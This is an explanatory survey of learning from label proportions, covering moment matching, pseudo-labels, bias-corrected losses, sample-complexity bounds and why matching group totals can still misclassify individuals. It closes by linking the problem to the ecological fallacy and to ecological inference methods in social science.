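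The third moment concerns groups of three instances, the fourth groups of four, and so on. All can be calculated from the known shares, but the number of label combinations grows quickly. Ma and colleagues stopped at the eighth moment with ten classes, for a total of about 44,000 combinations up to that moment, and at the third with 100 classes, because the fourth would have raised the total from about 177,000 to 4.6 million. The first few additional moments brought most of the improvement in accuracy.

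### Accuracy with random and structured bags

Random bags are formed without regard to their contents, for example by shuffling a data set and cutting it into equal pieces. Structured bags group instances that have something in common, such as the same district or patient. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of making bags from CIFAR-10. Besides random bags, they made "cluster bags", drawn mainly from one or a few groups of similar images. For "α-first bags", they drew the class shares at random, usually close to equal, and then picked images to match those shares. The table gives accuracy in percent.

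| Bags | Method | 16 images | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Proportion matching | 93.5 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| Random | Moment matching | 94.0 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| Cluster | Proportion matching | 93.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| Cluster | Moment matching | 94.0 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 75.2 |
| α-first | Proportion matching | 91.0 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 61.4 |
| α-first | Moment matching | 93.5 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 70.7 |

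These figures are optimistic because each is the highest test accuracy a network reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires labelled test images.

Accuracy falls as bags grow, partly because there are fewer of them. The 50,000 training images make 3,125 bags of 16 but about 390 bags of 128. Larger random bags also have more similar label proportions. The standard deviation of a class's share across random bags is 7.5 percentage points for bags of 16 and 2.7 points for bags of 128.

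Similar reasoning probably explains the results for α-first bags. Their shares vary by only about 3 points, whatever the bag size. At 32 images per bag, they are much more alike than random bags, and proportion matching was 20 points less accurate on them. At 128 images per bag, the two kinds vary about equally, and accuracy was about the same on both.

Cluster bags differ from each other more than random bags do, which helped proportion matching when the bags were large. So structured bags are not always harder to learn from, but methods derived for random bags can fail on them. Two such methods, EasyLLP and GeneralUPM, got about 11% accuracy on cluster bags, roughly chance.

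The type of bag matters even more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With bags of 128, proportion matching reached 17.7% on random bags, 46.1% on cluster bags and 5.2% on α-first bags. Moment matching reached 23.8%, 45.7% and 7.2%, so it didn't help on cluster bags.

The blood-cell test is closer to a real use. It had 13 cell types and 219 training bags that each held one patient's cells, plus 26 bags of cells from unidentified patients. Proportion matching classified 77.4% of the test cells correctly, though the result varied greatly between runs, and moment matching classified 93.9% correctly. The difference was larger for the F1 score averaged over cell types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones. Proportion matching scored 29.1% and moment matching scored 69.8%. But Ma and colleagues calculated the cell-type proportions from cell labels, so the test did not include the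 measurement errors of a real blood test.

### Pseudo-labels and pretrained networks

Many recent methods keep the proportion-matching loss and add provisional labels for individual instances, called pseudo-labels. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, require the pseudo-labels to match each bag's known counts exactly. They choose the labelling with those counts to which the network assigns the highest probability. Constraint-driven learning uses the same idea.

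Suppose a bag of three messages contains one spam message, and the network gives them spam probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would mark the first two as spam, but the most probable labelling with one spam message marks only the first. With many classes, trying every labelling would take far too long, so the program treats the choice as a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. The program assigns each instance to one label, at a cost of minus the logarithm of the predicted probability, and gives each label exactly its known number of instances.

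The network makes predictions on a slightly altered copy of each image, such as a flipped or cropped one, and the program derives the pseudo-labels from these predictions. The network then trains to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy, which also makes its predictions more consistent. To limit the damage from bad pseudo-labels, training ignores any whose predicted probability is below 0.6. In the example, it would ignore the second message, because its pseudo-label, "legitimate", has a probability of 0.4.

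The table gives accuracy in percent with random bags. The last column is for a network trained on individual labels. MiniImageNet is a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

| Data set | Method | 16 images | 32 | 64 | 128 | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Proportion matching | 91.6 | 88.6 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | With pseudo-labels | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
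| CIFAR-100 | Proportion matching | 71.3 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 25.9 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | With pseudo-labels | 80.3 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 79.9 |
| MiniImageNet | Proportion matching | 64.5 | 55.4 | 27.6 | 9.1 | 74.0 |
| MiniImageNet | With pseudo-labels | 66.9 | 59.5 | 38.6 | 19.0 | 74.0 |

On CIFAR-10, pseudo-labels nearly closed the gap to full supervision, even with bags of 128. On MiniImageNet, which is harder and has fewer images, a large gap remained.

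These figures are not directly comparable with those for moment matching, because the networks and training differed. But proportion matching got fairly similar results on CIFAR-10 in both papers, 65.0% and 60.0% with bags of 128. So the pseudo-labels and the distorted copies probably account for most of the difference between 94.5% with pseudo-labels and 66.7% with moment matching.

Exact counts also seem to make pseudo-labels more reliable, since they prevent the pseudo-labels from all falling into a few classes. Ma and colleagues compared their method with SoftMatch, a general semi-supervised method whose pseudo-labels don't have to match each bag's counts. Combined with proportion matching, SoftMatch reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with bags of 128, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy dropped from 80.1% with bags of 16 to 2.4% with bags of 32. An earlier method without pseudo-labels, which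 added only a consistency term to proportion matching, reached 63.9% on CIFAR-10 with bags of 128, no better than proportion matching alone.

All of these bags were formed at random, so it is unclear how well the method would work when each bag is a district or a patient. Pseudo-labels also add computation: on CIFAR-100, one pass through the training data took 51 to 57 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for proportion matching.

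Another approach trains a network on unlabelled images before using the shares. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image and different ones to different images. *Robust Label Proportions Learning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts with contrastive learning, then uses the bags' shares to train a first classifier. It then refines that classifier's pseudo-labels, separates the confident ones from the rest, and uses both sets to train the final classifier.

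Bag size matters less when the representations are good, because the label proportions are then only needed to match groups of similar images to classes. FLMm, an earlier method that combines contrastive learning with a deeper network, reached 66.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with bags of 16 and 61.3% with bags of 128.

*Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions in the Era of Large-Scale Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that a lightly fine-tuned version of CLIP, a large pretrained model, clearly outperformed all the leading LLP methods. CLIP originally learned to match images with their captions, which often name what an image shows, so it had already received much of the information that individual labels would provide.

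## Correcting the loss when only group totals are known

Proportion matching trains a classifier to predict bag averages accurately, but the goal is low error on single instances. These aims can conflict even with unlimited data. The conflict is easiest to calculate for squared loss and random bags.

### How proportion matching can prefer a worse classifier

Let y be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and let h be the filter's spam probability for a message. The filter's error on the message is y − h. Over all messages, this error has a mean m and a variance v. The individual squared loss is the average squared error:

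individual loss = v + m²

In a bag of k messages, the known share minus the average prediction equals the average of k errors. In a random bag these errors are independent, so their average has mean m and variance v/k, and the expected squared bag error is v/k + m². Multiplying by k doesn't change which filter has the lowest value, and makes the comparison easier:

matching score = v + k · m²

Random errors partly cancel in a bag average, but a constant error doesn't cancel at all. Matching therefore counts the squared mean error k times, while the individual loss counts it once. With bags of ten, this can reverse the order of two models:

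| Model | Variance v | Mean error m | Individual loss | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Matching chooses B, although A is better on individual messages. The models tie with bags of five, and B wins with larger bags. Collecting more bags makes the wrong choice more certain.

*Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves by example that matching group totals can select the less accurate classifier. In terms of e-mail, suppose there are three equally common kinds of message: spam with a link, legitimate mail with a link, and spam without a link. Only two filters are available. One marks every message with a link, which gives the correct share of spam, two thirds, but is wrong on two thirds of the messages. The other marks every message without a link, which gives too small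 a share of spam but is wrong on only one third of the messages. With enough groups of at least seven messages each, matching each group's share of spam using the squared loss almost certainly selects the first filter. Using the log loss also leads to the first filter unless the number of groups is exponentially large in the group size.

Matching works much better when one of the available classifiers is always right. Li and colleagues analyse a version that uses yes-or-no predictions and picks the classifier that gets the count exactly right in the most bags. Each mistake moves the count up or down by one, so an odd number of mistakes can't cancel out. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of messages makes an odd number of mistakes in about 33% of random bags of ten, and gets the count wrong in all of those bags. A classifier that almost always gets the count right must therefore be right about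 nearly every message or wrong about nearly every one, and they rule out the second possibility separately. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of bags needed for an error rate of ε grows as 1/ε. Statisticians call this a fast rate because the usual requirement is 1/ε².

Real labels are rarely so predictable. In *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for noisy labels. If the model can represent the true probability of a positive label for every input, only those probabilities minimize the expected matching loss, for both the squared loss and cross-entropy. They also trained a logistic regression that could not represent the true probabilities, using 100,000 synthetic examples grouped at random into bags of 500. The matching loss fell during training, but the loss on individual test examples rose.

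The damage depends on whether the model can correct its average prediction. If the program could also choose a copy of model A with every prediction raised by 0.1, the copy would have a mean error of zero and score 0.10 on both measures. Matching would select this copy, which would be better than either original. An intercept often allows this kind of correction. Li and colleagues suggest that matching does well in practice because neural networks are flexible enough to get both the average and the individual predictions nearly right.

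### The EasyLLP correction

Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues propose a method called EasyLLP, which estimates the individual loss itself. It replaces each unknown label in a bag with the number

k(α − p) + p

where α is the bag's share of positive labels and p is the overall rate. For a bag of ten messages with α = 0.4 and p = 0.3, this gives 10 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The bag contains four spam messages, and the nine messages other than the one in question should contain 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on average. That leaves 1.3 for this message.

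The substitute is right on average, even though a value like 1.3 is not a possible label. In a random bag, the other k − 1 messages contain (k − 1)p spam messages on average, whether or not this message is spam. Subtracting that number from the bag's spam count, kα, therefore leaves y on average. A bag with two spam messages would give −0.7, and over many bags such errors average out.

The same substitution works for any loss with two possible labels, because every such loss is linear in the label. Applebaum and colleagues write it as

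loss = f₁ + y · f₂

Here f₁ is the loss if the label is 0, and f₂ is the extra loss if the label is 1. For the squared loss, f₁ is h² and f₂ is 1 − 2h. With a substitute label of 1.3, the estimated loss for a message is f₁ + 1.3 · f₂. The average estimate is 0.11 for model A and 0.15 for model B, so the correction restores the right order.

The price is noise. The substitute label has a variance of k · p(1 − p), or 2.1 for bags of ten with p = 0.3. For bags of 1,000 it is 210, a standard deviation of 14.5, while the true label's standard deviation is only 0.46. Averaging over the messages in a bag doesn't remove this noise, because they all get the same substitute. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2023) show that the variance of a bag's average estimate is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

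k · p(1 − p) · (average of f₂)²

The noise is smaller for rare labels, such as purchases after a click. It can become much larger as a network's predictions approach 0 or 1, because under the log loss f₂ has no upper or lower limit. For example, f₂ is 0 for a prediction of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01 and 9.2 for 0.0001. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues switched to a loss that limits this effect, EasyLLP still did worse than proportion matching, but by less.

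### Centring the loss

The variance grows with k only through the average of f₂. Centring removes that average before multiplying by the bag's surplus or shortage of positive labels. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the averages of f₁ and f₂ over all inputs, and let F be the average of f₂ in one bag. Applebaum and colleagues use this estimate:

bag loss = μ₁ + p · μ₂ + k(α − p)(F − μ₂)

EasyLLP multiplies k(α − p) by F instead of F − μ₂. The extra term, k(α − p) · μ₂, is zero on average because α equals p on average, so removing it doesn't change the average estimate.

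For example, suppose there are two bags of ten messages, p is 0.3, and the filter's average prediction over all messages is also 0.3. Then μ₂ is 0.4 for the squared loss.

| Bag's share α | Average prediction in the bag | k(α − p) | F | EasyLLP: k(α − p) · F | Centred: k(α − p)(F − μ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Both methods average −0.1, but EasyLLP's values vary between 0.3 and −0.5. The centred term is negative because the filter predicts more spam in the bag that has more of it. This agreement between predictions and bag totals is the only evidence about individual messages that random bags provide.

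As bags grow, α − p and F − μ₂ both shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which cancels the factor k in front. Without centring, F doesn't shrink, so the variance grows in proportion to k. Applebaum and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate is at most 2.5 times the average of f₂² for any bag size.

A program can estimate p by averaging the bags' shares, and μ₁ and μ₂ from unlabelled inputs alone. Because μ₁ and μ₂ change as the model learns, the program recalculates them during training from the other bags in the same batch. Including the current bag would make the estimate of μ₂ depend on F, which could undo the reduction in variance.

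The squared loss has two simpler corrections. Li and colleagues subtract the surplus (k − 1)m² from the matching score, which gives 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11 for model A. The corrected score is right on average, but its variance still grows with the bag size when m isn't zero. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the overall averages from both the share and the predictions, squares the remaining gap, and adds m² once, which gives 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 for model A.

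They compared the noise in their estimate with the noise in Li and colleagues' estimate, using a simulation where the input x is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance of a positive label is x², and the model predicts x. The variance of their estimate stayed at about 0.034 as bags grew, but rose to 0.055 for bags of 256 because a batch of 1,024 examples leaves only three other bags of that size for estimating the average prediction. The variance of Li and colleagues' estimate grew in proportion to the bag size. It would be about 4 for bags of 256 if the overall averages were known exactly.

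### How many bags are enough

With less noise, the same data can support a better guarantee. The table shows how the excess loss depends on the number of instances n and the bag size k. Excess loss is the trained model's expected individual loss minus that of the best available model. The "realizable" rows assume that the class contains the best possible predictor, which for these losses is the one that predicts the true probabilities. All rows with bags assume that the bags are random and don't overlap.

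| Training data and method | Excess loss | With n = 1,000,000 and k = 100 | Conditions on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags, EasyLLP | k/√n | 0.1 | Bounded |
| Bags, centred | √(k/n) | 0.01 | f₁ and f₂ have finite average squares |
| Bags, centred, realizable | k/n | 0.0001 | Squared loss, or log loss with bounded scores |
| Individual labels | 1/√n | 0.001 | Standard conditions |
| Individual labels, realizable | 1/n | 0.000001 | Standard conditions |

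The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the model class, so the numbers are useful for comparison but do not predict actual losses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) proved the two centred rates for the squared loss, and Applebaum and colleagues extended them to other losses. An earlier bound by Li and colleagues, k³/n, is 1 in this example and so gives no useful guarantee. It also applies only to the realizable case, in which some classifier never makes a mistake.

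Applebaum and colleagues proved their guarantee for a slow procedure that compares every pair of models in a finite class. To limit the effect of rare, very large losses, the procedure divides the bags into groups, averages the estimates in each group and takes the median of those averages. Their experiments used ordinary gradient training, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

In terms of the number of bags, M = n/k, the centred rates are 1/√M and 1/M, which do not depend on the bag size for a given M. Training on M individually labelled instances gives the same rates, so a random bag is about as informative as one labelled instance, however many instances it contains.

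Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. They consider two candidate models with the same average prediction, one of which gives the true probabilities. The average squared difference between the models' predictions is β. Identifying the right model takes at least on the order of k/β instances, or 1/β bags, provided k is itself at least on the order of 1/β.

A larger bag is no more informative than a smaller one, because the difference between the models' predicted counts grows no faster than the noise. Suppose that β is 0.01, so the models' predictions typically differ by 0.1, and that labels are close to coin flips. In a bag of 100, the differences partly cancel and the predicted counts differ by about 1, while the actual count varies by about 5. In a bag of 10,000, the figures are 10 and 50, so the ratio is still one to five. Telling the models apart therefore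 takes on the order of 100 bags at either size, or 10,000 instances with the small bags and a million with the large ones.

For someone collecting data, the number of reported totals therefore matters more than the number of instances behind them. If the groups are random, 500 totals covering 10,000 clicks each give no better guarantee than 500 totals covering 100 each. Splitting the larger groups before counting would help a lot, but it would also reveal more about each person.

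Some problems are much easier than this worst case. If the two models' average predictions differ by 0.1, their predicted counts in a bag of 100 differ by 10, which is easy to see against a variation of 5. Li and colleagues give the extreme example of choosing between a classifier that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no". The share of "yes" labels in the bag gives each classifier's error rate, so grouping the labels loses no information needed for the choice. Grouping makes models hard to distinguish when their average predictions are the same.

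### Results on images and advertisements

Li and colleagues compared the methods on telling odd from even handwritten digits (MNIST) and animals from machines (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of test images each method got wrong. EasyLLP and matching use the log loss, and the last column gives the results for Li and colleagues' corrected squared loss.

| Task and model | Bag size | EasyLLP | Proportion matching | Corrected squared loss |
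|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large network | 10 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Digits, large network | 100 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Digits, large network | 1,000 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Animals or machines, large network | 10 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Animals or machines, large network | 100 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Animals or machines, large network | 1,000 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Animals or machines, linear model | 1,000 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

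Each figure is an average of ten runs. The learning rate was chosen by test error, so all the figures make the networks look somewhat better than they are. With bags of 1,000 images, the networks barely beat the 40% error of always answering "animal", which is unsurprising because the 50,000 training images make only 50 such bags.

Being right on average did not make EasyLLP accurate. On the digits with bags of 100, it made about seven times as many mistakes as proportion matching, and it tended to overfit as training went on. In the table, EasyLLP did clearly better only with the linear model. The bias of matching doesn't explain that result well. Matching is biased there because a linear model can't represent the true probabilities, but the corrected squared loss should remove that bias, and its error rate was also 28.5%. EasyLLP with the squared loss was wrong on 45.7%.

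Correcting the loss did speed up training. When Li and colleagues computed each update from the whole data set, matching seemed to get stuck for about 25 passes on the animal task, while the corrected loss got unstuck much sooner. A new network's average prediction is usually far from the true rate, so the surplus (k − 1)m² is largest at the start. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also found that their centred loss helped most when training was short, although in their tests it was the most accurate method at every bag size.

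Applebaum and colleagues measured log loss instead of the error rate because advertisers need accurate probabilities. Matching was best with small bags. With large bags, their centred loss was best on every task except the digits. They also tested both methods by predicting clicks on 37 million advertisements displayed in one week. The model predicted each block of 65,536 advertisements before training on it, and the program estimated p again for each block because the click rate changed over time. Matching again did well with small bags, and the centred loss was much better with large ones.

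### Bags that are not random

EasyLLP and the centred losses all assume that a bag's members are independent. The correction assumes that the rest of the bag contains positive labels at the overall rate p. In structured bags the actual rate differs from p, and multiplying by k turns a moderate difference into a large error.

Suppose that the two mailboxes from the earlier example, with 80% and 20% spam, hold 100 messages each, so that p is 0.5. EasyLLP gives every message in the first mailbox a label of 100 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 30.5, and every message in the second a label of −29.5. The average over both is still 0.5, but training on these labels rewards a filter for recognizing the mailbox. The centred estimate has the same fault:

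| Filter | True squared loss | Centred estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every message 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Classifies every message correctly | 0 | −17.5 |
| Marks the whole first mailbox as spam and nothing in the second | 0.20 | −29.5 |

A squared loss can't be negative, so the last two estimates are impossible. Training would still select the filter with the lowest estimate, which is wrong on a fifth of the messages, over the perfect one. This probably explains why EasyLLP and GeneralUPM (Applebaum and colleagues' centred loss) did no better than chance on the "cluster bags" in Ma and colleagues' tests. Proportion matching doesn't use p and gives the perfect filter a score of zero, so it is the safer choice for structured bags.

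The mean map has the opposite weakness, since it needs bags whose label shares clearly differ.

The shares can show that bags aren't random. With p = 0.5, the share in a random bag of 100 has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so shares of 80% and 20% are each six standard deviations from the expected 50%. Shares that vary about as much as chance predicts are weaker evidence that bags are random, because bags can differ in their inputs without differing much in their labels.

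Advertising campaigns are unlikely to be random bags, since different campaigns reach different people and sell different things. In their advertising test, Applebaum and colleagues shuffled the advertisements in each block before grouping them, so the good results with large bags may not carry over to totals for real campaigns.

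## How a model can meet every constraint and still be wrong case by case

Even if noise, bias and structured bags are no longer problems and a filter matches every known total exactly, it can still misclassify many messages, though the totals limit how many.

### How many mistakes a perfect match allows

In the example of 100 messages, 30 of them spam, the filter can flag exactly 30 messages in about 2.9 × 10²⁵ ways, all of which give the right total. If t of the flagged messages are spam, the filter misses 30 − t spam messages and wrongly flags 30 − t legitimate ones, for a total of 2(30 − t) mistakes. Its accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

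Flagging 30 messages at random catches 9 spam messages on average, for an accuracy of 58%. That is worse than flagging nothing, which is right 70% of the time but misses the target. Most sets of 30 messages do about as badly as a typical random one. Only about one in 2.3 million reaches 80% accuracy, so a filter that does this well almost certainly used information beyond the total.

Let π be the share of the rarer class. If a model assigns the correct share of instances to that class, it has as many false alarms as misses, and neither can exceed a share π of all instances. Its error rate on individual instances is therefore between 0 and 2π. Random guessing with the right total gives an average error rate of 2π(1 − π).

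This limit is less reassuring than it looks when a class is rare. If 1% of clicks lead to a purchase, a classifier that predicts the right number of purchases is wrong on at most 2% of clicks, even if it misses every purchase.

With more than two classes, a classifier that predicts each class in the right proportion can have an error rate of up to twice the share of instances outside the largest class, or 100% if the largest class covers half the data or less. In the CoNLL03 news text, one class covers 84% of the words, so such a classifier could be wrong on 32% of the words. With ten equally common classes, it could be wrong on every instance.

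All of this assumes definite predictions. If only the average probability has to match, the filter can make even more mistakes. Suppose it gives 58 legitimate messages a spam probability of 0.51 and the other 42 messages 0.01. The average is 0.30, as required, but with a threshold of one half the filter is wrong on 88 messages, because it flags the 58 legitimate ones and misses all 30 spam messages.

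A missed target is more informative than a met one. If the filter flags 42 messages when only 30 are spam, at least 12 of the flags must be wrong.

### Totals for smaller groups

If we know the total for each of several groups, we can apply the limit to each group and add up the results. The table shows this for different ways of dividing the same 100 messages. The last column assumes that a filter flags the right number of messages in each group but picks them at random.

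| Known spam counts | Possible labellings | Most mistakes possible | Average mistakes when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 60 | 42 |
| 15 of 50 and 15 of 50 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 60 | 42 |
| 25 of 50 and 5 of 50 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 60 | 34 |
| 24 of 30 and 6 of 70 | 7.8 × 10¹³ | 24 | 21 |
| 30 of 30 and 0 of 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the messages into two groups with the same share of spam rules out most of the labellings but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes a model can make. The worst case improves only when spam is the majority in one group and the minority in another. When every group contains a single class, the totals give the label of every message.

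Random bags give little information about individual labels unless they are very small. If a fraction π of all messages is spam and each bag holds k messages, a model that matches every bag's spam count but guesses which messages are spam has an average error of 2π(1 − π)(1 − 1/k). For 30% spam, that is 21% for pairs, 38% for bags of ten, and 42% for one large group.

The high accuracy of some methods can't come from the counts in each bag alone. The pseudo-label method reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with random bags of 128 photographs, while assigning the right number of each label at random within those bags would have given about 11%. The rest of the method's accuracy came from what the photographs in different bags have in common.

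### Swapping two labels

Suppose a bag contains two messages, one of which is spam. A filter that gives each message a spam probability of 0.5 has the right average. Moment matching rules out this filter by also requiring the two probabilities to multiply to 0, so one message must get 1 and the other 0.

But the targets don't determine which message gets the 1. Swapping the two predictions doesn't change their sum, their product, or anything else we can calculate from the bag's counts. The correct filter therefore gets the same score as the one that is wrong on both messages.

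Larger bags have the same problem. With two classes, matching the moments of every order up to the bag size fixes all the probabilities in the bag, because the moments determine a polynomial whose roots are those probabilities. But it doesn't fix which message gets which probability. A model that assigns the true probabilities to the wrong messages within a bag therefore gets the same score, on every moment that Ma and colleagues use, as a model that assigns them correctly.

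Constraints that depend on the input can rule out some swaps of predictions between instances. If we know the spam share among messages containing "free", swapping the predictions for a message with that word and a message without it usually changes the average prediction for messages containing "free", but swapping the predictions for two messages that both contain it doesn't. In general, swapping the predictions for two instances has no effect on a constraint that treats them identically.

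### What settles the choice in practice

A classifier applies the same parameters to every message, so it can't choose each label separately. Suppose one bag contains a message with "free" and a message with "meeting", and one of the two is spam. Either word could be the sign of spam. If a second bag contains two messages with "free" and both are spam, a filter that uses only these two words has to treat "free" as the sign. It then has to label the "free" message in the first bag as spam and the "meeting" message as not spam.

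Even a million more bags like the first would not have settled the choice. Sharing features across bags also misleads the model when a feature means different things in different bags. In a gym's mailbox, for example, most messages containing "free" may come from members asking about a free trial, and a filter that learned to treat the word as a sign of spam in other mailboxes will flag them.

A simple model also leaves far fewer wrong labellings that fit the constraints. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 messages, and a filter with a separate feature for every message can produce all of them. By a standard result on linear classifiers, a filter with two features and an intercept can produce at most 9,902, and only some of those flag exactly 30 messages. But a simple model may also be unable to produce the right labelling, and then proportion matching may select a model with good totals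 over one that makes fewer mistakes.

When several sets of parameters still fit, training picks the one with the smallest parameter penalty. The penalty spreads weight over words that occur together, and it also favours common phrases over rare ones. If one phrase occurs in all the messages that need a higher score, a single weight of 2 is enough. If ten different phrases each occur in a tenth of them, the model needs ten such weights, and the penalty is ten times as large. This works well if the common phrase is typical of spam, but a phrase can also be common because everyone in one mailbox uses it.

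### Learning the group instead of the label

The two equal-sized mailboxes from the earlier example contain 80% and 20% spam. If a mail server adds the same footer to every message in the first, a filter can match both totals exactly with an intercept of about −1.4 and a weight of about 2.8 on the footer. It then repeats the flat solution in each bag, giving every message in the first mailbox a spam probability of 0.8 and every message in the second 0.2.

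As before, marking one whole mailbox as spam misclassifies a fifth of the messages, and this filter also can't rank messages within a mailbox. A filter that classified every message correctly with near-certainty would need larger weights, so the penalty on large weights can lead training to choose the filter that relies on the footer.

The footer is evidence of spam, since a message from the first mailbox is more likely to be spam. But the loss doesn't reward the filter for learning anything else. If the filter is used on a third mailbox without the footer, it will give every message a 0.2 probability of being spam.

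A flexible network can do the same with many groups. In bags of blood cells grouped by patient, for example, slight differences in staining might identify each patient. The network could then memorize the share of each cell type that goes with each shade, and match every total without learning to recognize any cell type. As with the Spanish messages, adding bags helps only if some of them break the pattern.

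### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists were studying a closely related mistake, the ecological fallacy, long before these training methods existed. It is the assumption that a relationship between group averages also holds between individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, demonstrated it with the 1930 US census, which recorded race, birthplace and literacy for about 97 million people aged ten or over. He compared correlations across individuals with correlations across the percentages for each state or census division.

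| Characteristic | Correlation with illiteracy, individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The averages greatly exaggerated the relationship for race and reversed it for birthplace. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, yet places with more immigrants had less illiteracy, probably because immigrants had mostly settled where other residents were more literate.

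Proportion matching would make the same mistake. With the nine divisions as bags and birthplace as the only feature, it would predict a lower chance of illiteracy for immigrants than for everyone else.

Robinson gave a formula that explains how this can happen. Rearranged, it is

r = ηₓ · ηᵧ · r(groups) + √(1 − ηₓ²) · √(1 − ηᵧ²) · r(within)

Here r is the correlation across individuals, r(groups) is the correlation across group averages and r(within) is the average correlation inside the groups. The squares of ηₓ and ηᵧ are the shares of each characteristic's variance that lie between groups. If both η values are 0.2, the first term, which is the only one that group averages reveal, can't be larger than 0.04 in size. With a perfect negative correlation between groups and a correlation of 0.2 inside them, r is still positive, at −0.04 + 0.19 = 0.15.

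Robinson also pointed out that the row and column totals of a two-by-two table don't determine the numbers inside it. The 100 messages are such a table, with the true label in the rows and the filter's decision in the columns. The rows total 30 and 70, and so do the columns, but the filter could catch anywhere from 0 to 30 of the spam messages.

He concluded that correlations between group averages aren't valid substitutes for correlations between individuals. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example of how misleading they can be. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the largest Black populations. In South Carolina, the relationship was reversed. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for Wallace.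 White voters in North Carolina were more likely to support him where more of their neighbours were Black.

### Bounds and regression

Ecological inference is the attempt to estimate such group-specific rates from totals anyway. It is common in U.S. court cases about racially polarized voting, because the ballot is secret.

Otis Duncan and Beverly Davis showed in 1953 how much one can conclude without any assumptions. In an example from *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009), a precinct has 100 Hispanic and 400 other registered voters, and a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. Between 0 and 90 of those votes came from Hispanic voters, so the rate of support is between 0% and 90% among Hispanic voters and between 0% and 22.5% among the others.

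Let T be the share of voters who chose the candidate and X the share who belong to the group. The group's rate of support is at least (T − (1 − X))/X, or zero if that is negative, and at most T/X, or one if that is greater than one. For the spam filter, T is the share of messages flagged and X the share that are spam. Both are 0.3, so the filter may have caught any share of the spam from 0% to 100%.

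Narrower answers require assumptions. Leo Goodman's ecological regression, also from 1953, assumes that a group's average rate of support doesn't depend on how large the group is locally. It fits a straight line to T against X across precincts and reads off the line's values at X = 0 and X = 1. This is the same calculation as proportion matching with the squared loss and a single yes-or-no feature, except that ecological regression can produce rates below 0% or above 100%.

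If the assumption is false, even unlimited data may not reveal it. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, consider a candidate who gets exactly 10% of the vote in every precinct. One explanation is that 10% of Black voters and 10% of white voters support the candidate in every precinct. Another is that white support is 10% + 0.1X and Black support is 0.1X, where X is the Black share of the precinct. White support is then 10 percentage points higher than Black support in every precinct. Both explanations give a total of 10% everywhere, so data from more precincts can't distinguish them.

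Jiang and colleagues let each group's support change along a straight line as the precinct's composition changes, then calculate which lines are compatible with the Duncan–Davis bounds. The published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* tested this on 8,430 data sets with known answers. For the 88% that met a rule for using the method, the intervals were about 44% narrower than the original bounds and still contained the true value about 99% of the time.

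### King's method and its critics

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. His model assumes that each precinct's two rates of support come from a common bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. After fitting the distribution to all the precincts, it estimates the rates in each one using only pairs that would produce the observed result, so the estimates always stay within the bounds.

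King presented his method as a solution to the problem, but Freedman and colleagues disagreed. In their tests on data with known answers, King's method was often far from the truth and no better than Goodman's regression. The neighbourhood model was the most accurate. It assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to voting within a precinct, and would attribute 18 of the 90 votes in the example to Hispanic voters. That assumption is hard to believe as a general rule, so the model's success is due more to the test data than to the model itself.

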